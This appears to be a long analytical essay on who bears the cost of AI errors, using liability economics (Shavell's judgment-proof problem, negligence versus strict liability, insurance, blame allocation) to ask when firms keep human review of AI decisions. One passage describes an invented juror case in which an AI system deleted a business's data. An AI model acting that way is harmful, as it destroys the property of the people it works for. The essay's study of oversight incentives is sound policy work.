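# Who Pays for AI Errors: Limited Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Keep Human Review

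## Why high stakes are expected to keep humans reviewing AI decisions

The cost of an AI system's mistake may fall on the organisation that used the system, the company that built it, an insurer, or a person who had no dealings with any of them. Who pays affects how much effort an organisation puts into preventing the next mistake. One common form of prevention is human review, in which a person checks an automated decision and can stop or correct it before it takes effect. For example, a claims handler might read an insurer's automated refusal before the letter goes out.

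The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system and decides whether a human checks it, while the developer is the organisation that built the model. An airline with a chatbot on its website is a deployer, and the company that supplied the chatbot's model is a developer. Courts have sometimes made the deployer pay. *AI Safety for Business* (International Business Times) describes a February 2024 ruling by a British Columbia tribunal that Air Canada was responsible for a chatbot that had misinformed a customer about a bereavement discount. Google is both developer and deployer when its own models write summaries above its search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable for those summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves.

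If deployers always bore the losses from mistakes, there would be good reason to expect them to be careful. The stakes-based argument holds that firms will keep human review wherever errors are very costly, because the firms themselves bear the cost.

### The argument in Narayanan and Kapoor

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a prominent version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which people can and should keep under control. They predict that as AI takes over more tasks, a growing share of human work will consist of controlling it. They expect market forces to drive most of this change: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They think regulation should add to this pressure and cover what market forces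 miss.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer evidence that organisations are slow to hand over consequential decisions. In earlier work, they and their co-authors listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk or child maltreatment. Most of these used decades-old statistical methods, and Narayanan and Kapoor give safety as a major reason. They also point to a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic, which did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They argue that a system normally has to perform reliably in less critical work before anyone trusts it with more critical work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that benefits and risks arise when organisations deploy AI, not when developers build it, which gives people and institutions many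 chances to intervene.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best case study is self-driving cars. Waymo, which deployed cautiously, leads the field in safety. Cruise deployed more aggressively and had worse safety outcomes. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the link between safety and commercial success is causal. That is plausible, but a regulator revoked Cruise's licence, and they call that a big part of why Cruise fell behind. The case shows that carelessness can ruin a company when a regulator is ready to act. It is weaker evidence that pressure from customers and competitors would have been enough.

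For the first decades of the automobile, Narayanan and Kapoor note, people did not regard safety as the manufacturer's responsibility, and standards and expectations took over a century to develop. *Product liability*, an October 2026 editorial in the newspaper DT Next, credits lawsuits with forcing the makers of cars and aeroplanes, among others, to change how they did business. On this account, manufacturers took up safety once others held them responsible for it. Crashes were just as deadly before then, but they cost the manufacturer less, so this history supports the stakes-based argument only where the stakes fall on the company making the decision.

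Narayanan and Kapoor note that races to the bottom on safety were common in garment making, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation, and attribute them to companies' ability to push the costs of poor safety onto others. They acknowledge that a deployer might be so large that its failure would bring down much else, making its eventual bankruptcy little consolation. They cite social media as a market that did not correct itself, partly because it is so hard to attribute a harm to a particular product.

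They are also sceptical of human review. They define keeping a "human in the loop" as having a person approve every AI decision or action, and they expect that in most settings this will turn into rubber-stamping or lose out commercially to "a less safe solution". They still predict that people will stay in control by some means. The argument that high stakes will keep humans reviewing AI decisions is therefore narrower than their claim, and evidence against it would not refute their whole position.

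Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight Institute essay of May 2026, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, does little to settle who should bear the loss, and it does not discuss liability or externalities as such. It responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify restricting what companies may release, and it concerns deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks. The essay favors resilience, meaning a better capacity to withstand and recover from harm, and counts it as an advantage that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies". Governments, hospitals, schools and power grids, among others, would do the work. That may be sensible policy against attackers, but it leaves a good part of the cost of guarding against AI with parties other than the companies that sell it. Their September 2026 paper, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of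 loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), addresses liability directly. It holds that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do and that policy should make this clear.

### A rule for keeping review

A little arithmetic makes the argument easier to test. Let L be the size of the loss an accident would cause. Let C be the yearly cost of review, including reviewers' wages and the delay they add. Let d be the fall in the yearly probability of an accident that review brings about. If the probability is p without review, it is p − d with it. Without review the deployer expects to lose p × L in a year. With review it expects to lose (p − d) × L and pays C as well. Review is worth its cost when the second total is no larger than the first, which reduces to:

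d × L ≥ C

Suppose a company's software approves large payments, and human review lowers the yearly chance of a serious error from 3% to 2%, so d is 0.01. The error would cost $50 million (L) and review costs $300,000 a year (C). The company should keep its reviewers because d × L is $500,000, which is more than C. The break-even loss is C divided by d, or $30 million. If each payment were ten times larger but the number of payments stayed the same, d × L would rise to $5 million. C would hardly change because the reviewers would read the same number of files, so higher stakes should favour review.

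The rule is harder to apply to tail risk, which is a small probability of a very large loss. Suppose review prevents a $10 billion accident that would otherwise happen once in 10,000 years. The rule values review at $1 million a year, but a deployer that abolished it would almost certainly see no difference for decades, so experience will not correct a wrong guess about d. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly regard estimates of catastrophic AI risk as personal judgements, because forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model to work from. The rule also assumes that the deployer weighs losses by their probability alone. A more cautious deployer would keep review at a somewhat lower value of d × L.

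### Whose loss the deployer counts

A company that applies this rule will use its own loss as L, so it will calculate the private value of review, which is the expected loss to the deployer that review prevents. The social value also includes the expected losses that review prevents for everyone else. The rule is sure to give the right answer for society only if the two values are equal, that is, if the deployer bears the whole loss.

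The people who decide to use an AI system often do not bear the full cost of its errors. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a chatbot that New York City launched in 2024 to advise people on running a business. It wrongly told owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The workers are third parties, because they could lose money even though they neither deployed the chatbot nor asked it the question. An externalized cost is the part of a loss that falls on people other than the one whose decision caused it, as when a haulier overloads its lorries and taxpayers pay to repair the road. Limited liability can have a similar effect, because shareholders can lose only what they invested in a company. If someone puts $10,000 into a restaurant and a kitchen fire there destroys the whole street, she loses the $10,000 but keeps her house. If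 the restaurant cannot pay for the street, the neighbours bear the rest.

Now suppose that the payments company would pay only $20 million of the $50 million loss, and people outside it would bear the other $30 million. Review is then worth only $200,000 a year to the company, less than the $300,000 it costs, so the company dismisses its reviewers. This leaves the company $100,000 a year better off but raises outsiders' expected losses by $300,000 a year. The company has calculated its own interest correctly, even though the total loss from an accident is still $50 million.

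Not every gap of this kind changes the decision. If the company had to pay $35 million, review would be worth $350,000 to it and it would keep the reviewers, even though others would bear the remaining $15 million of the loss. Where review is cheap and effective, the stakes-based argument can hold even if others bear a fair amount of the loss. It fails when the break-even loss, C divided by d, is more than the deployer would pay but less than everyone together would lose. A deployer with a reputation to protect may also review more than is useful to society, because customers who leave after a scandal are a loss to the company but a gain to the competitor they move to.

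### Whether reviewers catch errors

This argument depends on d, which is how much review reduces the probability of an accident, and high stakes do not guarantee a high d. If a reviewer approves everything, d is zero, and the cost of review is not justified however large the potential loss.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled over 100 experimental studies of people and AI systems doing the same task separately and together. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The losses appeared in decision-making tasks, which make up most of reviewers' work. Content-creation tasks showed significantly greater gains.

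For d, the average matters less than whether the human or the AI was the stronger partner. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that where the human was stronger, the combination beat the human alone by an average of 0.46. Where the AI was stronger, the combination fell short of the AI alone by an average of 0.54. A reviewer is therefore likely to remove errors in the first situation, but in the second a deployer could lower its error rate by removing the reviewer. Margondai and colleagues caution that results varied widely between studies, and that most of the experiments predate today's leading models and often used simple classifiers.

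In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI. They had AI agents search the literature, select the studies and extract the results, and they plan to rerun the process as new papers appear. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35), by a somewhat wider margin than in 2024. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, those from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some extraction errors may remain. Still, the pattern is the same as in 2024, and the two sets of studies barely overlap.

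These results are only indirect evidence about review. The experiments cover people working with an AI in many arrangements, not just reviewers who can stop a decision, and they measure average performance. A reviewer might do slightly worse than the software on routine cases and still catch a rare, bizarre output that would have ruined the company, and averages cannot show whether that happens. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that adding a person adds protection, particularly as models improve and outperform human experts on more tasks.

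Two further findings in Margondai and colleagues suggest that d can shrink after a deployer has set up review. They describe automatic endorsement, in which people accept the AI's output without checking it, as the main way such teams fail. They also discuss a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which experienced doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after clinics introduced AI assistance. If the drop reflects lost skill, people who rely on a system gradually become worse at noticing its errors. The evidence is thin because the study followed only nineteen doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection.

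### Cheaper checks that do the same work

Human review can be expensive and its effect uncertain, so a deployer may have good reasons to replace it. Narayanan and Kapoor list many alternatives. Auditors can test a system before and during use. Monitoring software can call in a person only when the system behaves unexpectedly. Circuit breakers halt operations past a set threshold, and designers can make actions reversible so that a mistake does less damage.

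The same rule applies when there are alternatives to human review, except that review is compared with the next best check. Suppose monitoring software would cost the payments company $100,000 a year and lower the yearly chance of an accident by 0.8 percentage points, while human review lowers it by one point. The extra 0.2 points from review are worth $100,000 a year on the full loss of $50 million but cost an extra $200,000, so replacing the reviewers with the software is right for both the company and society. A company that would bear only $20 million of the loss would make the same switch, since the software would still be worth $160,000 a year to it, more than its $100,000 cost.

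Removing human review is therefore not by itself evidence of too little care. Judging a particular case requires knowing what replaced the reviewers, how well it works, and how much of the loss the deployer expected to pay. If the payments company would bear only $10 million, the software is worth $80,000 a year to it, and it will not buy the software either, even though it would save everyone combined $400,000 a year.

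## What economic theory says about losses larger than a firm can pay

Economists call a person or company judgment-proof if a court could award more in damages than they can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), the standard account of how this changes behaviour, concluded that judgment-proof parties tend to take too little care and to do too much of whatever creates the risk.

### How limited assets change the calculation

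Suppose someone with $30,000 causes $100,000 of harm. He loses $30,000, the same as if the harm had been only $30,000. Shavell argues that people and companies will disregard any liability beyond what they own. If L is the loss and A is what the company can lose, the company will plan for the smaller of the two, min(L, A).

In Shavell's model, each extra dollar spent on care reduces the probability of an accident by less than the dollar before. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that spending, L the loss from an accident and A the company's assets. Society does best when x minimises x + p(x) × L, the cost of care plus the expected loss. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, restate Shavell's result in these terms. A risk-neutral company minimises x + p(x) × min(L, A) instead. Society gains from more care until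 the last dollar spent lowers p(x) × L by one dollar. If A is less than L, the company stops sooner, when the last dollar lowers p(x) × A by one dollar. Shavell found that a party with few enough assets takes no care, and that above that point care rises with assets.

The following example is illustrative. A company's AI system could cause a $10 billion loss, and the chance of this is 1% a year without human review and 0.5% with it. Review costs $2 million a year. Its social value is 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million a year, so it is worth 25 times what it costs. The company, however, counts only what it can lose:

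| What the company can lose (A) | Yearly value of review to the company | Yearly cost of review | Does it keep review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0.5 million | $2 million | No |
| $300 million | $1.5 million | $2 million | No |
| $400 million | $2 million | $2 million | Break-even |
| $1 billion | $5 million | $2 million | Yes |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $2 million | Yes |

The company with $300 million drops review and saves $500,000 a year, while everyone else's expected annual losses rise by $48.5 million. The company with $1 billion undervalues review by a factor of ten but keeps it because review is cheap.

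Undervaluing review matters more if the company can choose a cheaper, weaker kind. Suppose spot checks cost $500,000 a year and lower the chance of an accident by 0.3 percentage points, while full review costs another $1.5 million and lowers it by a further 0.2 points. Spot checks are worthwhile for any company with more than about $167 million to lose, but upgrading to full review is worthwhile only above $750 million. A company with $500 million to lose would choose full review over no review, but it would choose spot checks if they were available. Full review would still be better for society, since the extra 0.2 points are worth $20 million a year.

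Limited assets also affect whether the company uses the system at all. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear power station capable of causing billions of dollars of damage. In the AI example, suppose the system earns the company $10 million a year before any accidents. With $300 million to lose and no review, the company expects to pay $3 million a year for accidents, so it still expects to make $7 million a year by using the system. Even with review, the expected loss to society as a whole would be $50 million a year, far more than the system earns. Society would be better off if the company did not use the system, so persuading the company to keep its reviewers would not be enough.

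### Why such a company will not insure itself

Shavell showed that a company facing a ruinous loss has less reason to buy insurance than a richer company, because much of the premium would pay for harm that it would never have paid for itself. For the person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm, seven tenths of the premium would pay for such harm. For the company with $300 million, a fair premium for $10 billion of cover would be $50 million a year even with review, compared with expected payments of $1.5 million without insurance. Shavell found that a company neutral about risk would buy no cover in this position, and that a cautious one would buy it only if its assets were above a certain level.

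If insurance is compulsory, its effect on human review depends on whether the insurer can tell that the company is reviewing its AI system's decisions. If the insurer can tell, dropping review will raise the fair premium from $50 million to $100 million, and the company will spend $2 million on review to avoid that. If the insurer cannot tell, the premium is the same either way and the company has no reason to review anything. Shavell expected insurers to be better at verifying equipment than behaviour. Human review is somewhere between the two, because an insurer can easily count reviewers but will struggle to find out whether they read the files.

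Lawmakers could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005) warned in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that such requirements can keep out parties who ought to take part. His 1986 paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has an expected damage of about $100,000. An owner willing to pay that $100,000 should be able to run the plant, but a rule requiring $2 million in assets might stop him.

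### Strict liability and negligence

The results so far assume strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less than due care, the level of care the law requires. Shavell found that limited assets reduce care less under negligence than under strict liability.

Suppose a court would treat human review as due care. If the company with $300 million keeps review, it spends $2 million a year and owes nothing if an accident still happens. If it drops review, it faces a 1% chance each year of losing everything, an expected cost of $3 million. It therefore keeps its reviewers, although it would dismiss them under strict liability. The break-even level of assets falls from $400 million to $200 million, or 2% of the possible loss, because review halves the chance of paying under strict liability but removes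 it under negligence. Shavell proved more generally that firms take adequate care under negligence unless their assets fall below a threshold, which is always lower than the harm.

This advantage depends on how well courts can tell which accidents carelessness caused. A careless company is normally liable only for harm that its carelessness caused, and in the example, half of the accidents would have happened even with review. If a court could tell which half, the company without review would pay only for the others. Its expected cost would be 0.5% of its assets, and the break-even would go back up to $400 million. Courts can rarely be so exact, so the true break-even probably lies between that and the lower figure.

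Under negligence, a company can also avoid liability by taking whatever care a court accepts as due, which may not be the care that prevents accidents. If a court is satisfied that a person signed off each decision, a company can escape liability with reviewers who approve everything, even though d is zero. Where due care does prevent accidents, some will still happen, and a company that took due care does not pay for them. Shavell points out that companies will therefore do too much of a risky activity under negligence, even if they have plenty of money. In the example, other people bear $50 million a year in expected losses as a result.

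### When a nearly insolvent firm takes too much care

Shavell assumed that care takes effort but doesn't reduce a party's assets, as when a driver pays attention to the road. Human reviewers have to be paid, so a company that employs them has less money left when an accident happens. Beard (1990) showed in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* that this can reverse Shavell's result, and that a party at risk of bankruptcy may take either too much care or too little.

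Miceli and Segerson explain why. A company bankrupted by an accident loses all its remaining money to its victims and other creditors, but they cannot take what it has already spent on care. If the probability of an accident is p, a dollar spent on care costs the company only 1 − p dollars on average, because it would have lost that dollar anyway with probability p.

Another hypothetical company has $9 million and a 50% chance of owing $10 million. Review would cost $1.2 million and lower that chance to 40%. It would prevent only $1 million of expected losses, so society would be better off without it. Without review, the company expects to lose half of its $9 million, or $4.5 million. With review, it spends $1.2 million and has a 40% chance of losing the remaining $7.8 million, for an expected total of $4.32 million. The company therefore pays for review, partly with money that its victims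 would otherwise have received.

Beard's result is important for companies that are likely to fail but makes little difference to tail risks. In the $10 billion example, a dollar of review costs the company at least 99 cents, and the break-even falls only from $400 million to $398 million. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes the same point about catastrophes, following a remark by Shavell.

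Beard's correction complicates the choice between liability rules. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) found that when care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence, the opposite of Shavell's ranking. Some of the extra care may be the wasteful kind Beard described, so more care is not necessarily better.

Miceli and Segerson also include the cost of going to court. If a trial would cost each side $200,000 and the company has to pay its own lawyers first, nobody gains by suing a company with less than $400,000. Such a company takes no care, because it will never have to pay. A company with slightly more money may spend enough on care that it is no longer worth suing.

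### Precautions that make an accident smaller

Human review mainly makes accidents less likely, while some alternatives, such as circuit breakers, mainly make them smaller. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003) found in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* that this distinction matters a great deal when a company cannot pay the full loss.

Suppose that a circuit breaker costs $1 million a year and would limit the loss from an accident to $1 billion instead of $10 billion. If the chance of an accident is 1% a year, the breaker would reduce total losses by an average of $90 million a year. It is worth nothing to the company with $300 million, which would go bankrupt either way. A better breaker that limited the loss to $250 million would save this company $50 million in an accident, or an average of $500,000 a year, which is still less than the breaker costs. The company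 would need at least $350 million for the better breaker to be worth installing.

Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that when a precaution affects only the size of the harm, a company either takes the right amount of care and stays solvent, or takes none and accepts that an accident will bankrupt it. In Shavell's model, by contrast, care declines gradually as assets fall.

They also found a case in which a company makes up for too little of one kind of care with too much of another. In their example, a shipowner can buy navigation equipment to prevent shipwrecks and lifeboats to save people if one happens. An owner who saves money on lifeboats would lose more in a wreck and may therefore spend too much on navigation. Similarly, a company without circuit breakers might employ more reviewers than it would need with them. Plentiful human review therefore does not always mean that a company is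 careful in other respects.

### What a company has to lose

The value of A is hard to measure because it depends on how much the people making the decision would lose in an accident, which can be much more or much less than the cash the company holds.

Debt reduces how much a company's owners can lose. If a company owns $1 billion of property and has borrowed $700 million against it, its owners can lose only $300 million. Accident victims cannot count on the other $700 million either, because lenders with a claim on specific property are generally paid first.

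Future profits increase what a company's owners stand to lose. The value of staying in business, which economists call franchise value, is part of a company's price on the stock market. Suppose a company has $50 million in the bank and expects to earn $50 million a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10%, those profits are worth $500 million today. An accident that destroyed the company would cost its owners $550 million, which is enough to make review worthwhile in the $10 billion example, though the cash alone would not be. This is a good reason to expect many companies, including start-ups with high valuations and little cash, to be more careful than Shavell's examples suggest.

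Franchise value is least reliable as an incentive to keep review when a company is in trouble. If expected profits fall to $20 million a year, the company is worth only $250 million to its owners, and review is no longer worth its cost. The company would then cut review while under pressure to cut its other costs too. A company may also expect a government rescue, which Trout lists as a separate distortion called charity hazard. Owners who expect a rescue have less to lose than the company's full value.

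Future profits can also discourage review. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues that the first company to sell a very capable AI system may win a disproportionate share of the market, which gives each company a reason to neglect safety to stay ahead. If review slows a product down, the cost of review includes the chance of losing that market to a competitor. A more valuable market increases both A and C.

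Owners can also arrange to have less at stake. A company worth $50 billion might run a risky AI system through a subsidiary that owns $300 million. Unless a court makes the parent company pay (known as piercing the corporate veil), the decision is the same as for an independent company with $300 million. In one New York case, a taxi owner, Carlton, divided his business among ten corporations. After one of his taxis injured someone, the court did not hold him personally liable, and the assets of the other nine corporations remained out of reach. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) treats bankruptcy as a strategy, in which a firm with too little wealth files as soon as a major accident occurs. Even if it used a subsidiary, a well-known parent company would still suffer some damage to its reputation.

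A similar question arises for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that each agent or group of agents act through its own limited-liability company, which would make it easier to trace harm to a human owner. The paper argues that limited liability does not mean no liability, because owners could lose their stake and existing law would sometimes make them liable for more. That is correct, but Shavell's reasoning implies that the size of the stake is crucial. If an owner puts $10,000 into a company whose agent could cause $1 million of damage, he has about as much reason to supervise it as if it could cause only $10,000. The paper allows that experience may show that owners need to bear more.

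### What managers and reviewers have to lose

A company's managers make its decisions, and they have much less to lose than the company does. Shavell's *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* (1997) studied this problem for employees in general. An employee who causes an accident usually faces nothing worse than dismissal. Shavell's example is an operator at a nuclear power station who earns perhaps $50,000 a year and could cause hundreds of millions of dollars of harm. The operator may take too little care even if the company would pay for all the harm and wants him to be careful.

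The same reasoning applies to a manager who decides whether to keep reviewers. Suppose she would receive a bonus of $100,000 a year for cutting the $2 million cost of review, but would lose a job worth $3 million over the rest of her career if an accident happened. Cutting review raises the yearly chance of an accident by 0.5 percentage points, so her expected loss is $15,000 a year. She gains by cutting it even if her company has $20 billion and would lose money from her decision. If she stays for five years, there is only about a 2.5% chance that her decision will cause an accident while she is there. Trout quotes the sociologist John Downer, who argues that short tenures and quarterly earnings reports make it hard to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents.

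Managers can also be more cautious than shareholders. A shareholder may own small stakes in a hundred companies and hardly notice if one goes bankrupt, while the manager earns her whole income from one of them. A board can also tie her pay to the company's results over many years. Whether managers reduce or worsen the problem depends on their contracts as well as the company's assets.

Reviewers are in much the same position as Shavell's operator. A reviewer who misses a disastrous error loses a job at most, which may be one reason people approve automated decisions without reading them. Shavell's remedy is to pay employees more than they could earn elsewhere, so that losing the job hurts more. He suggests the power company might pay its operator $70,000 instead of $50,000. But a company has too little incentive to do this, because the extra pay is a cost to the company but only a transfer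 for society. If the company in the $10 billion example had to pay 20% more to get attentive reviewers, review would cost it $2.4 million a year. The break-even would rise to $480 million, although review would cost society no more than before.

### Companies with far more than $400 million

A supporter of the stakes-based argument can reply that the companies most people worry about have far more than $400 million to lose. Several technology companies have market values above $1 trillion. For them, min(L, A) equals L for almost any accident that has ever happened, so limited liability gives them no reason to drop review.

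Trout largely agrees. He thinks insolvency matters for firms with considerable assets only in large catastrophes, and he finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof in the traditional sense. He works for an AI insurance company, but this finding does not obviously serve its interests, because judgment-proofness is the textbook justification for compulsory insurance. He still makes a similar recommendation, because he thinks competition, overconfidence and the difficulty of profiting from safety research are bigger problems for the developers.

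The reply is right about most losses, including some that would bankrupt the company. A company that can lose $100 billion will spend $2 million a year on review if that lowers the chance of ruin by 0.002 percentage points, even if it could not pay the whole loss. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) suggests that spending on safety against extreme risks probably stops rising with the amount a company could lose once that amount is large enough. If so, a very large company and an enormous one may take about the same care.

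The reply fails for losses that are both extremely large and extremely unlikely. Suppose that review costs $2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss by one in 100,000. Review is then worth $10 million a year to society. A company would need at least $200 billion to lose before review was worth its cost to the company, so the company with $100 billion counts only $1 million of benefit and drops review. Friedman cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and he argues that an AI system could help to cause something worse. A few companies have a market value above $125 billion, though much of that value would disappear in a disaster, and none could pay $16 trillion.

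Trout's finding is also about developers, but deployers usually decide whether to keep human review. Many deployers are small. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a classic judgment-proof problem because the providers are often young companies with limited funds. It adds that these companies often limit their liability by contract, and that clients who could not afford a lawyer are poorly placed to sue.

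Suppose a company has $3 million to lose, and an error in its software could cost its clients $20 million in total. Paying a lawyer to check the documents would cost $100,000 a year and lower the yearly chance of the error by two percentage points. The check would reduce expected losses by $400,000 a year for the clients and the company together, but by only $60,000 for the company itself. The company would need at least $5 million to lose before hiring the lawyer made financial sense for it.

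## What economic theory says about losses that fall on other people

A company with ample assets to pay damages can still pay for only a small part of the harm it causes, because victims never seek compensation, cannot prove their case, or have no legal claim. Let s be the share of the total loss L that the deployer pays. If an accident causes $10 billion in total losses and the deployer pays $1 billion, s is 10%.

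### A company with $20 billion

In the earlier $10 billion example, review costs $2 million a year and is worth $50 million a year to society. This time the deployer has $20 billion, enough to pay for the whole accident. If it expects to pay only a share s of the loss, review is worth s times $50 million a year to the deployer. This is less than the cost of review when s is below 4%, so the deployer drops review.

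Limited assets and a low share can be put into one rule. The company keeps review if:

d × min(sL, A) ≥ C

| Assets (A) | Share paid (s) | Loss the company counts | Yearly value of review to the company | Does it keep review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 100% | $10 billion | $50 million | Yes |
| $20 billion | 10% | $1 billion | $5 million | Yes |
| $20 billion | 3% | $300 million | $1.5 million | No |
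| $300 million | 100% | $300 million | $1.5 million | No |
| $300 million | 3% | $300 million | $1.5 million | No |

A remedy works only if it raises the smaller of the two limits. Better access to the courts would not increase what victims recover from the company with $300 million unless its assets also grew. Compulsory insurance would not increase what they recover from the company with $20 billion and a 3% share, because its insurer would cover only the $300 million that the law makes it pay. Trout likewise argues that insurance in general can regulate a company only as far as its liability extends.

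The rule can overstate a company's incentive to keep review when s is a probability. Suppose a company with $1 billion has a 10% chance of a court holding it liable for the whole $10 billion. The rule gives min(sL, A) as $1 billion, which implies that the company keeps its reviewers. But it would lose its $1 billion only one time in ten, so its expected loss is $100 million, and it values review at $500,000 a year and drops it. A company that could pay in full would have the same expected loss from a 10% chance of paying everything as from a certainty of paying 10%.

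### Why the share can be low

If the $10 billion consisted of $1,000 taken from each of ten million people, hardly anyone would pay a lawyer to recover their share. Class actions, in which many victims sue together, exist partly for this reason, but not every country makes them easy. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) reports that securities litigation is practically unknown in the United Kingdom because the legal system lacks the procedures that class actions need.

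Victims who do sue have to prove that the company caused their loss. This is hard with a deep learning system because even the developer often cannot reconstruct what went wrong, as the lawyer Htin points out in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. Where technical complexity makes causation excessively difficult to prove, the EU's Product Liability Directive has courts presume it. Under negligence, the victim must also show that the company took too little care. Courts often use the Learned Hand formula, which treats a company as negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm times its size. This is close to the rule d × L ≥ C, and it uses the whole loss rather than the company's share. If a court applied it accurately to a company that victims could easily sue, it would push the company towards the level of review that is best for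 society. But Htin argues that nobody knows what the precaution should cost. If a hospital uses a tool because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see, it is hard to say how much effort a doctor should spend checking it.

Some harms take years to appear. A company that discounts future costs at 10% a year counts a dollar due in 20 years as 15 cents. Society should discount later harms too, but perhaps at 3%, which makes the same dollar worth 55 cents. The company therefore behaves as if it bore only 27% of the loss, even if it is certain to pay in full. After 20 years, the company may also have closed, or the records of what its software decided may be lost.

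The law does not compensate every loss. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list misinformation, discrimination and lost privacy among the harms that AI companies can impose on others, and conclude that those who cause such harms generally do not suffer them. They doubt that even a tax could deal well with privacy loss and discrimination, partly because these are hard to measure. Damages are hard to set for the same reason. If a hospital's software exposes a patient's diagnosis to her neighbours, she may suffer greatly without losing any money.

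The effects of these obstacles multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that the law compensates half of the loss, people with 30% of the compensable losses make a claim, half of those can prove causation, and courts put half of the blame on the deployer. The deployer then pays 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 of the loss, or 3.75%. None of these figures is extreme, yet the company with $20 billion would drop review. If courts put all of the blame on the deployer, its share would double to 7.5% and the company would keep its reviewers.

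### How blame is divided

The last of those figures depends on how the law treats a harm with several causes. Suppose a jury decides that a victim who lost $100,000 was 10% to blame, the deployer 30% and the system's user 60%. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own fault, so the deployer pays $30,000. If the user has no money, the victim gets nothing more. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $90,000 from the deployer. A solvent deployer's share is therefore higher under joint and several liability, particularly when the others at fault have little money. A 2026 Colorado law on automated decisions directs courts in some discrimination cases to divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

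People also tend to blame the AI system, which cannot pay anyone. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans, recruited online, to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice and an AI system that deleted a business's data. The jurors first divided fault between the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

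In the first round, 69 of the 190 participants in this analysis (36%) gave the AI system some of the fault. Three of them divided the fault for a leaked manuscript in the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. In the second round, one moved the AI system's 15% to the deployer, raising the deployer's share to 55%. Another raised the other three shares in proportion, which brought the deployer's to 47%. The third cut the deployer's share to 30% and blamed the victim and the user more. Under proportionate liability, the deployer would pay $55,000, $47,000 or $30,000 of a $100,000 loss.

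Among the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, 71 moved at least some of that blame to the user or the victim. This count assumes a baseline in which the deployer absorbs all of the AI system's fault, which Nguyen and colleagues do not commit to. If the neutral baseline is instead to raise everyone's share in proportion, blame shifted to users or victims in only 26 of 95 answers. The second figure better indicates whether jurors favour deployers, and it suggests that most do not. The jurors also worked alone from short descriptions, whereas a real jury hears evidence and deliberates. The experiment gives a reason to expect s to be somewhat lower when people see the software as at fault, but not to collapse.

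### Bargaining between developer and deployer

If the law divides blame badly between a developer and a deployer, the two companies can agree to share the risk differently. Nguyen and colleagues note that both are likely to be corporations, which can make such an agreement before any harm occurs or in a settlement afterwards. This reasoning goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that parties who can bargain easily will reach an efficient arrangement whichever of them is initially liable.

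Suppose the developer could halve the chance of the $10 billion accident by spending $1 million a year on retraining its model, while the deployer could halve it by spending $2 million a year on human review. If the developer is liable, it will retrain the model, and if the deployer is liable, it can pay the developer to do so. Either way, the companies spend $1 million a year less than they would on human review.

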